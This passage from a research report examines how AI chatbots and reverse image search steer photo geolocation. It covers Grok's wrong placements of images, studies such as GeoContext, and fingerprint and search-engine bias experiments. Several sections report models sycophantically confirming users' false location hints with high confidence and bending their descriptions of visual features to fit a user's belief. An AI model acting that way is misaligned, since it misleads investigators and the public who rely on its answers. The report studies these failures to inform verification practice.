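Journalists established the location with their own evidence. The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to coordinates in Minab, and EFE marked features that its images shared with an aerial view in Google Maps. But El Universal's *Grok, IA de X comete error algorítmico* reports that Grok's later correction reached fewer people than its original accusation. One user had written that they could never have imagined the once prestigious agency illustrating a story about Iran with a photo of Kabul.

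Politics may explain much of this apparent automation bias. According to El Colombiano's *Alucinaciones de la IA Grok y verificación periodística desatan polémica*, the accusations about the school came from supporters of Israel and the United States. People who already distrusted the coverage had a reason to welcome Grok's answer, and some of them might have believed the same claim from an anonymous account. Automation bias would be the better explanation if people whose politics the answer contradicted also repeated it, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

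Not everyone accepted Grok's answers. El Mostrador's *El día que la agencia EFE salió a desmentir a Grok* (2026) describes a series of complaints from users before Grok corrected its answer about Minab. The cases can't show how common acceptance was, because they don't include a count of the people who saw Grok's first answer and ignored it. They also concern acceptance by the public. The professionals who appear in them rejected Grok's locations, though this is partly because fact-checkers wrote most of the reports.

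### Errors that nobody had to believe

Chatbots also named wrong places in Full Fact's 2026 trial, but the trial provides no evidence that anyone accepted them. The reporters had already fact-checked each claim when they asked the chatbots a neutral question about it, so a wrong answer was unlikely to mislead them.

Some of the suggested locations were far from the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok identified a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also identified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Grok labelled a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. When ChatGPT placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, it also gave a street, a date and the name of an Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first.

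The companies objected to the method. OpenAI told Full Fact that the reporters had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given it links to social media posts instead of the images. The second objection matters here because a model that never received the image couldn't have geolocated it. Some of the wrong locations may also have come from the claims in the questions.

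Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online, and Full Fact had previously seen chatbots correct themselves by citing its articles. The retest therefore can't show whether the website would have debunked the claims when they were new.

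When someone uses a chatbot to confirm a location, a correct answer may come from the image or from somebody else's published geolocation. After the Minab bombing, Grok's correction listed EFE among its sources. A journalist who then treated EFE and Grok as two confirmations would have counted the same work twice.

*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes how Full Fact's staff independently geolocated the scene to a street near Glasgow Central Station and compared details in a photo with other images and reports. Grok had also insisted that the photo was AI-generated.

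### No known case from a newsroom

There seems to be no public case of a newsroom or professional investigator publishing a wrong location because an AI system suggested it. The nearest examples are the social media users who repeated Grok's answers.

One possible reason is that professionals catch these errors. They usually have more time than someone replying to a post, often work with editors, and risk their reputations if they get a location wrong. In the maze experiments, even a larger bonus made people more careful.

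Another possibility is that such cases don't come to light. Someone has to notice that a published location is wrong, and the newsroom then has to explain how the error happened. Newsrooms often correct errors without explaining their cause. DW, for example, corrected a misspelled name in its article about Grok and apologised without giving a reason for the mistake, though readers would hardly expect one.

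Errors caused by AI suggestions could easily stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that newsrooms have published 20 wrong locations because of such suggestions. If each error has a 10% chance of being spotted and corrected, and one correction in ten mentions the AI system, there is a 1% chance that the system's role in any given error becomes public. The chance that it stays hidden in all 20 cases is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%.

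## When the system agrees with the investigator's guess

An investigator's prompt can also bias the model towards the wrong location. Suppose the promenade photo arrives with the caption "Riot in Marenza tonight". She gives a chatbot the photo and the caption and asks whether this is Marenza. The model answers yes and mentions the palms and the balustrade. She now seems to have two sources for Marenza, but the model may only have repeated the caption. If she already favours Marenza, confirmation bias makes her unlikely to question why the model agreed.

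Investigators often have a place in mind before they ask an AI model to locate a photo, which is why Bellingcat named the city in the early test of Bing and Bard that GIJN republished. A correct hint saves time, but a model can detect an incorrect one only from what the photo shows.

Nearly all the research on this tests models without investigators, so any effect on investigators is an inference.

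### Repeating an imprecise hint

In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how models use a location supplied by the user. They gave street-level photos from 109 sites in 30 cities to five models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large and a small version of Qwen3-VL. In the first of two tasks, they asked where the photo was taken, either with no hint or after the sentence "I took this photo near X". X was a real place 0.5 to 6 kilometres from the site, so the hint was true but imprecise.

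They varied how far away X was and how useful it was as a reference point. A text-only AI model rated usefulness from 0 to 5, based on how often locals or tourists would use the place to say where they are. Usefulness differs from fame, since people may read about an odd museum online but never navigate by it.

The models gave the hint as their answer 24.6% of the time. They repeated the farthest hints almost as often as the nearest (24.6% versus 27.4%), although repeating a distant hint causes a bigger error. The rate was 24.4% for the most useful reference points and 22.9% for the least useful. Gemini 3.6 Flash repeated the hint least often (12.2%) and the small Qwen model most often (42.3%).

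The hint's effect depended on the photo. At 65 sites, the models without a hint came within a kilometre of the true location less than half the time. When they were given a hint up to 3 kilometres off at those sites, their typical answer was exactly as far off as the hint. At the other 44 sites, their answers were much closer, and the farthest hints typically led to answers about a quarter as far off as the hint. Models thus rely on the user's guess most when the photo has few clues, which is also when an investigator most needs an independent opinion.

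The prompt probably increased the repetition, because it required a neighbourhood and a building and did not allow "unknown" as an answer. When Zhang and Wang allowed "unknown", 43.6% of responses named no building.

Warning the models that the hint might be inaccurate made them repeat it less often. But their accuracy improved only at the sites with usable clues, by 3.9 percentage points. Making three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence, such as road markings and vegetation, had no measurable effect on accuracy.

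### Confirming a false location

The second task is closer to asking "is this Marenza?" Zhang and Wang showed each model a photo with a claim that it was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The model had to answer yes or no and state its confidence. The false claims named places between 150 metres and 6 kilometres from where the photo was taken.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False, 150–300 m away | False, 3–6 km away |
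|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | about 79% | about 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | about 35% | about 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | about 26% | about 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | about 61% | about 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | about 72% | about 48% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's measures of sensitivity and bias. Overall, the models accepted 37.7% of the false claims, and in 83.8% of those cases they gave a confidence of at least 0.8. Opus 5 was the exception, giving confidence that high in only 9.8% of its false acceptances.

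These results are more reliable than those of the first task because the scoring only required comparing two known coordinates. In the first task, Zhang and Wang had to convert place names into coordinates, and they found and corrected four faults in that conversion, one of which had reversed their main result. The second task's pooled result was still inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, mainly because the models differed so much.

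Many of these false acceptances would be harmless to someone who only needs the city, since a place 200 metres away is usually in the same city. When Zhang and Wang replaced the photo with one from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, although Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1%.

An investigator's wrong guess may well fall between the distances in these two tests. Marenza and Castelvo are 60 kilometres apart and look alike, and nobody seems to have measured how often a model confirms one town when the photo shows the other. Models may reject distant places more easily mainly because those places look different. If so, a similar-looking town 60 kilometres away could be as hard to reject as the next street.

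### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the photo shows Marenza. She asks a model that outputs "yes" for 95% of correct guesses and 80% of wrong ones (these rates are invented). Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the chance from 50% to 54%. If the model output "yes" for only 10% of wrong guesses, the same answer would raise the chance to 90%. An investigator who sees only the "yes" can't tell which kind of model she is using.

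The rates in the table give likelihood ratios from 1.3 for Haiku 4.5 to 3.6 for Opus 5. If the investigator's guess had a 50% chance of being right, a "yes" would raise that chance to 56% with Haiku 4.5 and 78% with Opus 5, provided the alternatives were like the false claims in the test.

A "no" can be more informative than a "yes". Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 6.5% of true claims and 64.9% of false ones, so if a claim had a 50% chance of being true, a "no" would lower that chance to about 9%. Opus 5 rejected more than half of the true claims, and its "no" would lower the chance only to 38%.

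Asking a second model helps little unless it makes different mistakes. Suppose a guess has a 50% chance of being right, and two models each agree with 90% of correct guesses and 30% of wrong ones. If the first model agrees, the chance rises to 75%. If the models' errors were independent, agreement from the second would raise it to 90%. But suppose that, among the guesses the first model agrees with, the second agrees with 95% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the chance only from 75% to 77%.

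Studies outside geolocation suggest that models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so choosing the two best models doesn't guarantee independent answers.

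A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, whereas a model locating a photo could name thousands of wrong places. If two models independently name the same town, their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than if they pick the same option in a legal test. But if the investigator asks both models whether the photo shows Marenza, they can only answer yes or no, so if both are wrong, they will give the same answer.

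Different training data may not prevent shared errors. Le Chat made the same error as Grok about the photo of Mariam Dawwas, although Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP articles (AFP, 2025).

### Captions and signs

A model may locate an image mostly from its caption. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) introduced KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 Street View images from South Korea, in *AI Knows Where You Are*. They gave ten models each image alone, with a vague caption about everyday life, or with a caption that revealed the place or its surroundings. OpenAI's o3 placed 38.2% of the images within 20 kilometres of their true location without a caption, 44.6% with the vague captions and 96.5% with the revealing ones. So without a caption, o3 failed to place at least 60% of the images that it placed correctly with a revealing one.

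These results show why a model's agreement with a caption is weak support for it, since the model may have needed the caption to name the place. They don't show how often a false caption misleads a model, because the captions were true. The models also date from April 2025.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, tested how models handle false information inside the picture. They used an image editor to change the signs in 5,111 photos, either removing the text or replacing it with plausible local text, unrelated text or the name of a place on another continent. Across 20 models, the median error rose from 282 kilometres with the original signs to 1,347 kilometres with the false place names.

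Among the third of photos whose false place name could be matched to a spot on the map, only 6.5% to 20.1% of answers fell within 50 kilometres of that spot, depending on the model. Compared with the version without text, false place names increased the average error by 1,577 kilometres, and unrelated text increased it by 959. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from confusing text in general, and only part of it from models following the false name.

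The models had to give coordinates without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead. Li and colleagues also instructed two older models to check for conflicts between the text and the scene. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the conflict in 49.0% of the photos with false names, up from 14.2%, but GPT-4o mini detected it in only 19.3%, down from 32.8%.

These were edited street signs, but a screenshot of a social media post also contains text. An investigator who uploads one gives the model the post's caption, even if her question doesn't mention a place.

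### "Where was this taken?" or "Is this Aleppo?"

A model asked "Where was this taken?" has to come up with a place, while one asked "Is this Aleppo?" can agree with the place named. None of the experiments described here compares the two questions directly. GeoContext comes closest, since it put both kinds of question to the same models with photos from the same set. But it counted an open answer as right if it fell within a kilometre and used a 150-metre limit for the yes-or-no claims, so its results can't show which kind of question leads to fewer errors.

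The case for the open question is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model names the right town for 60% of photos and answers "Marenza" for only 5% of photos of other towns. If the investigator already thinks Marenza has a 50% chance and the model names it without prompting, the chance rises to 92%. But if the real alternative is Castelvo, and the model answers "Marenza" for 30% of photos of Castelvo, the chance rises only to 67%.

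Experiments with text questions suggest that naming an answer makes a model more likely to choose it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that recent GPT and Claude models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models often switched to that option. They followed the claim more often when the user stated it as a belief than when it came from a neutral third party, and more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Pasting a news agency's caption may therefore influence a model more than writing "I think this is Aleppo".

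In some cases, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that the user would never see the answer. This made little difference, so the models don't seem to have agreed mainly to please the user. A model that resists suggestions isn't necessarily better at judging them. In a set that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. It also rejected most of the true locations in GeoContext.

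The exact wording affects agreement in less predictable ways. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no right answer, such as naming a cat. The models agreed with "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time on average. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement by 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the models. Ending with "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points, while ending with "maybe?" raised it to 68%.

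A photo gives a model far more evidence than a cat's name does, so these figures don't carry over to geolocation. They do suggest that an investigator who sounds unsure may still get her own guess back. Parikh also treats "Is Luna the better choice?" as the neutral version, although it already names an answer, as "Is this Aleppo?" does.

Other questions assume part of the answer. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models by changing neutral questions about images into leading ones, such as "Why are there five ducks in the image?" for a picture of six. The equivalent in geolocation would be "Which street in Aleppo is this?" *SWAY* (2026) found that six models tended to go along with such assumptions in moral judgements, preferences and debates. In some cases, telling them not to made the problem worse.

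The reasons a model gives may not reveal that the investigator's guess influenced it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs that a user's false belief has affected a model's reasoning about an image. One is that the model's descriptions of visual features change to fit the belief. If the investigator suggests Marenza, where the headland is on the right, the model might report it on the right even though the photo shows it on the left. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a poor test. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research found the question can make models abandon correct answers.

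### How people respond to agreement

An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives some idea of how such agreement affects people, though it did not involve geolocation. In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, the first of which was 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence.

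The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 would feel that the guess was confirmed, although that sequence fits both rules. Similarly, the palms fit both Marenza and Castelvo. The Paper warns that people who search from a wrong candidate gather support for it.

With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead took its sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. Participants who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those who used one that Batista and Griffiths had instructed to confirm each participant's guess.

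They argue that this can happen even to someone without confirmation bias. A person who updates her beliefs correctly will still become too confident if she treats examples as independent evidence when the chatbot has chosen them to fit her guess. An investigator who asks for features that support Marenza as the location, and counts each one as separate evidence, would make the same mistake.

Professional investigators may do better than these participants, who spent a median of 5.4 minutes on an abstract puzzle and had no other way to check the rule. An investigator can compare Marenza's headland with the photo herself. But if she tells the model that the photo shows Marenza and then asks it to make the comparison, her guess may still influence the answer.

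## Comparison with reverse image search

A reverse image search can also steer an investigator towards a place. If she uploads the promenade photo and the first result is a travel page titled "Marenza in spring", she sees a suggested town before she has studied the picture, much as she would with a chatbot.

Nobody seems to have measured whether reverse image search results anchor the professionals or lay people who see them. The Temple University experiment could have compared reverse image search with AI geolocation, but its rules forbade image search. The closest evidence comes from studies of fingerprint examiners who work through computer-ranked lists, and of lay people who used search engines to check news stories or compare cars.

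### What each tool returns

Tools such as TinEye and Google's image search reduce an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns to a digital fingerprint and search a database for the same fingerprint, as Columbia Journalism Review explains. *From Verification to Amplification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google sorts the results into two pages: "Exact Matches", for identical or nearly identical copies of the image, and "Visual Matches", for images that only look similar.

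An exact match leads to a page that usually has a date and a caption, and sometimes a photographer's name. An ordinary Google search for the Valencia flood photo that Grok placed in Venice found news articles that had published it with a clear credit. According to a Google News Initiative training page, the results also give the image's size, which helps an investigator find a larger, uncropped copy.

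When a reverse image search finds an earlier copy of a photo, the copy's date can be more useful than its caption. If a promenade photo shared as evidence of tonight's riot was already online in 2021, it can't show the riot, even if every caption names the wrong town. But the old copy doesn't establish where the photo was taken, because its caption may also be wrong.

When reverse image search finds a similar image, the investigator can compare it with her own. A chatbot may give only a list of reasons for the location it suggests, so she has to find pictures of the place herself.

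| Result | What she can open | Typical false lead | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The page, with its date, caption and credit | An old wrong caption that other sites have copied | An earlier copy, or the photographer |
| Similar image | The other photo and its page | A lookalike building | A difference in the layout of fixed objects |
| Suggested location | A map of the place and any links | A plausible wrong town | A feature the model left out |

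The tools also differ in how they fail. Reverse image search finds no copy of an image that nobody has published, as is often the case with new eyewitness footage. AI models nearly always name a place, as Bellingcat's 2026 test showed.

When reverse image search fails, it can return nothing useful, whereas an AI model may still suggest a wrong place. The model can therefore lead to more errors even if both tools succeed equally often. Suppose each tool leads to the right place for 120 of 200 photos. For the other 80, the search finds nothing useful in 60 cases and a wrong caption in 20, while the model suggests a wrong town every time. If an investigator catches three-quarters of the wrong leads from either tool, she accepts 5 false locations from the search and 20 from the model.

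A reverse image search that finds no matches can also mislead an investigator. Columbia Journalism Review reports that GPT-5 labeled a real Reuters photo from Gaza AI-generated on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. An investigator who takes a lack of matches as proof that a photo is new makes a similar mistake.

### Image matches that repeat the false claim

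Lin and colleagues tested what Google returns for misleading images. They took 95 images that American fact-checkers had debunked in August and September 2024 and searched for each one on seven days over the following two weeks. They sorted the top results by whether each page repeated or refuted the false claim.

| Content of the page | Exact matches | Visual matches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false claim | 37.2% | 10.9% |
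| Debunks the claim | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant | 32.1% | 78.9% |

Among exact matches, debunkings outnumbered repetitions of the false claim only in the first position, by 41.7% to 37.1%. Someone who opened several results would therefore usually see the false claim more often than the correction, and could mistake a single wrong caption for a consensus if they counted each page as a separate source.

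Genuine photos with false captions, the type that matters most for geolocation, had the worst results. Lin and colleagues scored each page of exact matches from −10, if every result repeated the claim, to 10, if every result debunked it. The average was −1.78 for these photos and 2.17 for AI-generated images. The sample was small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but the corresponding gap for visual matches was statistically significant.

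The results improved at first and then got worse. In the researchers' model, they were best about 7 to 10 days after the fact check came out. But the first search took place the day after the fact check. A journalist who looks up a clip on the evening it appears is searching before any fact check exists, so she will probably see fewer corrections than these figures suggest.

The figures may also understate how useful reverse image search is. Lin and colleagues counted a page as relevant only if it contained the image and dealt with the same issue as the fact check. By that definition, a 2021 news report that used the promenade photo with its correct caption would seem to be irrelevant to a claim about tonight's riot, even though it is what an investigator hopes to find. Such pages may partly explain why nearly a third of the exact matches counted as irrelevant.

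The audit therefore shows that Google often fails to return a ready-made debunking, but not how often it returns evidence that could support one. It covered only search results, so it can't show what people believed after seeing them.

### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Police can run a fingerprint from a crime scene through an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a list of candidate prints, most similar first. A professional examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the scene. This task resembles working through a page of reverse image search results.

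For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim inserted altered lists of candidate fingerprint matches into the normal casework of 23 experienced examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner received lists of 10 or 20 candidates for 160 marks, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. Most lists did not contain the true match. In the others, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom.

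The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches overall, with similar rates at the top of the list (26.2%) and the bottom (26.3%). Position mattered only when they compared the prints quickly, when they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. The abstract of the journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), reports an effect of position on misses without this qualification.

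Examiners also spent longest on the true match when it was at the top, but a third experiment with new prints found no significant effect of position on comparison times.

For an investigator, the false identifications are more worrying. The examiners made 49 in the first experiment, mostly in the first two positions on the list. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 were slips, such as a double click on the wrong button, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

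One explanation is that examiners trust the top of the list too much. Another is that the prints at the top looked more like the mark, which is why AFIS ranked them highly. Dror and Wertheim reject the second explanation because some false identifications occurred when the true match was lower down the same list. Their argument isn't conclusive, because an examiner could miss the true match and then choose the next most similar print, which would also tend to be near the top.

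The second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that position no longer reflected similarity. False identifications were again more common near the top. But there were only 31, too few to test whether position had the same effect in shuffled and unshuffled lists.

Ranking could have a stronger effect in image search. The examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, while an investigator can stop at the first building that looks right. She can also open street-level images of that building, whereas an examiner has only the two prints.

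### Lookalikes in a large database

The size of the collection also affects the risk. Dror and Wertheim used a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints, so it probably contained few close lookalikes. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a print to the wrong man, partly because it had searched tens of millions of prints. It took a search of that size to find such a close lookalike.

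The same thing can happen with buildings. Suppose one building in a million looks enough like the hotel in the promenade photo to fool an investigator. A collection of 100,000 buildings would probably contain none of these lookalikes, but one of 100 million would contain about 100. A match that would be convincing in a folder of local postcards is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from a search of the whole web.

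Faces pose a similar problem. In crowdsourced face-matching experiments, *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) found that when faces were harder to match, inaccurate suggestions misled people more, and people were less aware of how accurate the suggestions were. If the same is true of buildings, investigators will follow wrong suggestions most often when the photo shows a hotel that looks like those in many other resorts.

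Confidence scores can change how similar people think two faces are without much changing which face they pick. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 lay people to compare a suspect's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the candidate with the highest score a similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.20 for the candidate with the lowest. But they picked the three candidates as the culprit almost equally often.

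The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, so the difference in ratings could be due to the score, the position or both. Most participants also did badly on a test of what they had just read. The experiment still gives a reason to measure an investigator's final answer separately from how similar she thinks two buildings look.

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly attached biographical details to the candidates. Participants most often picked the one who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. The nearest equivalent in image search is the page title next to a similar photo. If the riot is rumoured to have happened in Marenza, a lookalike hotel labelled "Marenza" may seem a better match than the same hotel without a label.

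Removing the ranking might reduce the bias, but it would also remove useful information. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* mentions a fingerprint service that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list. Dror and Wertheim think it is too early to recommend this, because when AFIS finds the true match, it is usually the top candidate.

### Trust in search results and belief in false news

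*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier research, that users of ordinary search engines also click on results because they appear near the top of the page, not only because they are relevant. They also tend to trust whichever view most of the results support. These habits would make a widely copied caption especially persuasive, though the studies in the review did not test image search.

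A large set of experiments on news shows that searching online can make people more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular articles, mostly within three days of publication, and told some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers provided the correct verdicts, but the participants were lay people.

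In the first of five studies, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%. The effect in the other studies ranged from 6.6 to 10.7 points. It persisted when people judged some of the same articles three to six months later, when more fact checks could have been available.

In the second study, the same people judged an article before and after they searched. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected their answer.

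Low-quality results seem to explain much of this. In the fifth study, browser software recorded what Google returned to participants. Searchers who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, but searchers who saw only very reliable sites were not. Aslett and colleagues note that they did not assign people to good or bad results, so this comparison can't prove that the results caused the difference.

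The wording of the query also affected the results. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article claiming that the United States faced an "engineered famine", 63% of searches with that phrase returned an unreliable source, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

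Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed the queries from this study. People who ended up rejecting a false article had made 1.82 queries on average, compared with 1.53 for those who believed it, and had used fewer words from its headline. Later queries also tended to return better sources. The extra queries may not have caused people to reject the article, though, because a person who already doubts a story has more reason to keep searching.

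Uploading a whole photo to reverse image search may have an effect similar to pasting a headline into a search engine. The search finds pages that contain the photo, and if the photo spread with a false caption, many of those pages will repeat the caption. Cropping the photo to the hotel would be like rewording the query, since it could lead to pages about the building instead of the riot.

These studies don't show that searching is bad for investigators. Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first study and 15 in the fifth. Finding other pages about a story seems to make people more likely to believe it, which helps when the story is true. An investigator who looks for the oldest copy of a photo and compares the surroundings it shows with a map does much more than find other pages.

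### One answer or a page of links

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model with an ordinary search engine more directly, though the task did not involve images. Ninety online workers chose between pairs of cars for a delivery service, using either a search engine that returned links or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave a written answer. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

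| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, four routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, task on which the model tended to err | 93% | 47% |

The language model halved the time without a significant loss of accuracy on the routine tasks. But for the last task, the researchers had picked a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong. It tended to give the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

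The 47% overstates how well people resisted wrong answers, because some participants chose the right car after phrasing their queries in ways that produced the correct answer. Everyone who received a wrong answer seems to have followed it, and none of them asked about the suspicious figure again. Even so, people who used the model rated its reliability about as highly as the others rated the search engine's.

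A page of links may have protected people because they could see the figures and compare sources. A single answer didn't show that the cargo space could be measured in two ways. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "Marenza" doesn't mention Castelvo, while a page of similar images might show both promenades.

The gap between the tools would probably be smaller for a misleading photo. Search engine users could easily find correct specifications for popular cars, but someone who reverse-searches a photo with a false caption may find the same caption on many pages. The language model was also an early one, and its users had no list of sources to open.

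Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help in a second experiment, with 120 online workers and an older model. Some participants saw numbers in the model's answer in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult task, 26% of participants without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw the red warnings and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence numbers in green.

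The highlighted warnings worked because people asked follow-up questions. Among participants whose first query requested the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with only 2 of 19 without it. When the first answer was reliable, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so, which suggests that the highlighting led people to check where they needed to.

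However, the conditions were very favourable. The researchers chose a task on which the wrong number was likely to come with low confidence, and they gave the tool the correct measurements for any follow-up question, so asking it again was enough to correct the error. Asking Grok again about the photo of Mariam Dawwas was not enough. A red label on a doubtful town would help an investigator most if it prompted her to check a map or another photo, and it would not help if the model gave the wrong town with high confidence.

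### AI answers above the image matches

The choice between the two tools is becoming less clear-cut because search products now place AI answers above image matches. An investigator who uploads one photo can get a suggested town at the top of the page and matching photos below it. According to GIJN, Google's AI Mode did best in Bellingcat's August 2025 test, so the top answer may often be good.

No available study seems to test this layout with images. The closest research concerns featured snippets, short extracts from web pages that a search engine displays above the other results. Elsweiler and colleagues cite studies in which inaccurate snippets significantly affected people's judgements of credibility. An AI answer in the same position seems likely to have at least as much influence, since it can include both a place and several reasons for it.

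The order matters because a page of matches lets an investigator see several candidates before she settles on one. If the answer "Marenza" appears above the matches, she may look for photos of Marenza and pass over the one from Castelvo. But the matches are now right below the answer, so checking it takes less effort than it would in a separate chatbot.

The combined page also makes it easier to count one source twice, because the AI system may have taken the town it names from a caption among the matches below. Columbia Journalism Review noticed that GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search and gave correct links to pages with the photo. An investigator who opens those pages can check the date and the credit.

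### What a direct comparison would need

The evidence shows that reverse image search and AI geolocation tools return different things to check, and that image matches often repeat false captions. A language model can save lay people time compared with a search engine but mislead them more when it is wrong, at least when they are comparing cars. An exact match may anchor an investigator less than a chatbot's answer because she can open the page behind it. But an old caption on a respectable news site could anchor her more, because she has good reason to trust it.

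A test comparing reverse image search with AI suggestions would require different photos from a test of AI suggestions alone. Researchers would need published photos, because a reverse image search would find no copies of unpublished ones. They would have to establish the true locations independently and include some photos with mostly correct captions online and some with mostly wrong ones. They could save the search results in advance so that every investigator saw the same page.

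One group would see "Marenza" as the caption of an exact match, another as the label on a similar building, and a third as an AI system's answer with reasons. A fourth would see the AI answer above the matches. If all four groups placed the photo in Marenza equally often, the source of the suggestion would matter little. If the group shown only the AI answer did so more often than the group shown the exact match, that would be the first direct evidence that an AI suggestion misleads investigators more than an old caption does.

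## What training and working procedures change

The European Broadcasting Union's academy scheduled a session called "Prompting for Geolocation" for 1 December 2025, as part of a course on prompting for journalists. EBU Spotlight describes demand as exceptionally high but doesn't report whether people who take the course catch more wrong locations afterwards, so it's unclear whether the training works.

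Practitioners also give advice, most of it untested. Dekens recommends geolocating a photo by hand before asking an AI model, and finding at least one contradiction in the model's answer before accepting it. In Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS advise investigators to document every step so that others can repeat it, and to let people with local knowledge lead. When they added an Arabic sign and military uniforms to a photo of flood rescues in Spain in their own trials, Gemini confidently placed it in Morocco, whereas someone from the area might have recognised the street despite the sign.

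The Berkeley Protocol sets international standards for open-source investigations that may end in court. According to Pagani-Cesa, it also raises awareness of bias. Awareness may not be enough, because a person can learn to define a bias and still show it. *Open Source Information's Blind Spot* (McDermott Rees, 2021) notes an advantage often claimed for open-source material, that it gives international criminal investigators a much broader range of sources and voices. An investigator who takes both the location and the reasons for it from one model loses some of that advantage.

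The best evidence on training comes from other fields. It includes one experiment with professional intelligence analysts, but none with people geolocating photos.

### Practising with a system that fails

One way to prepare investigators for wrong suggestions is to give them some in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels and gas flows.

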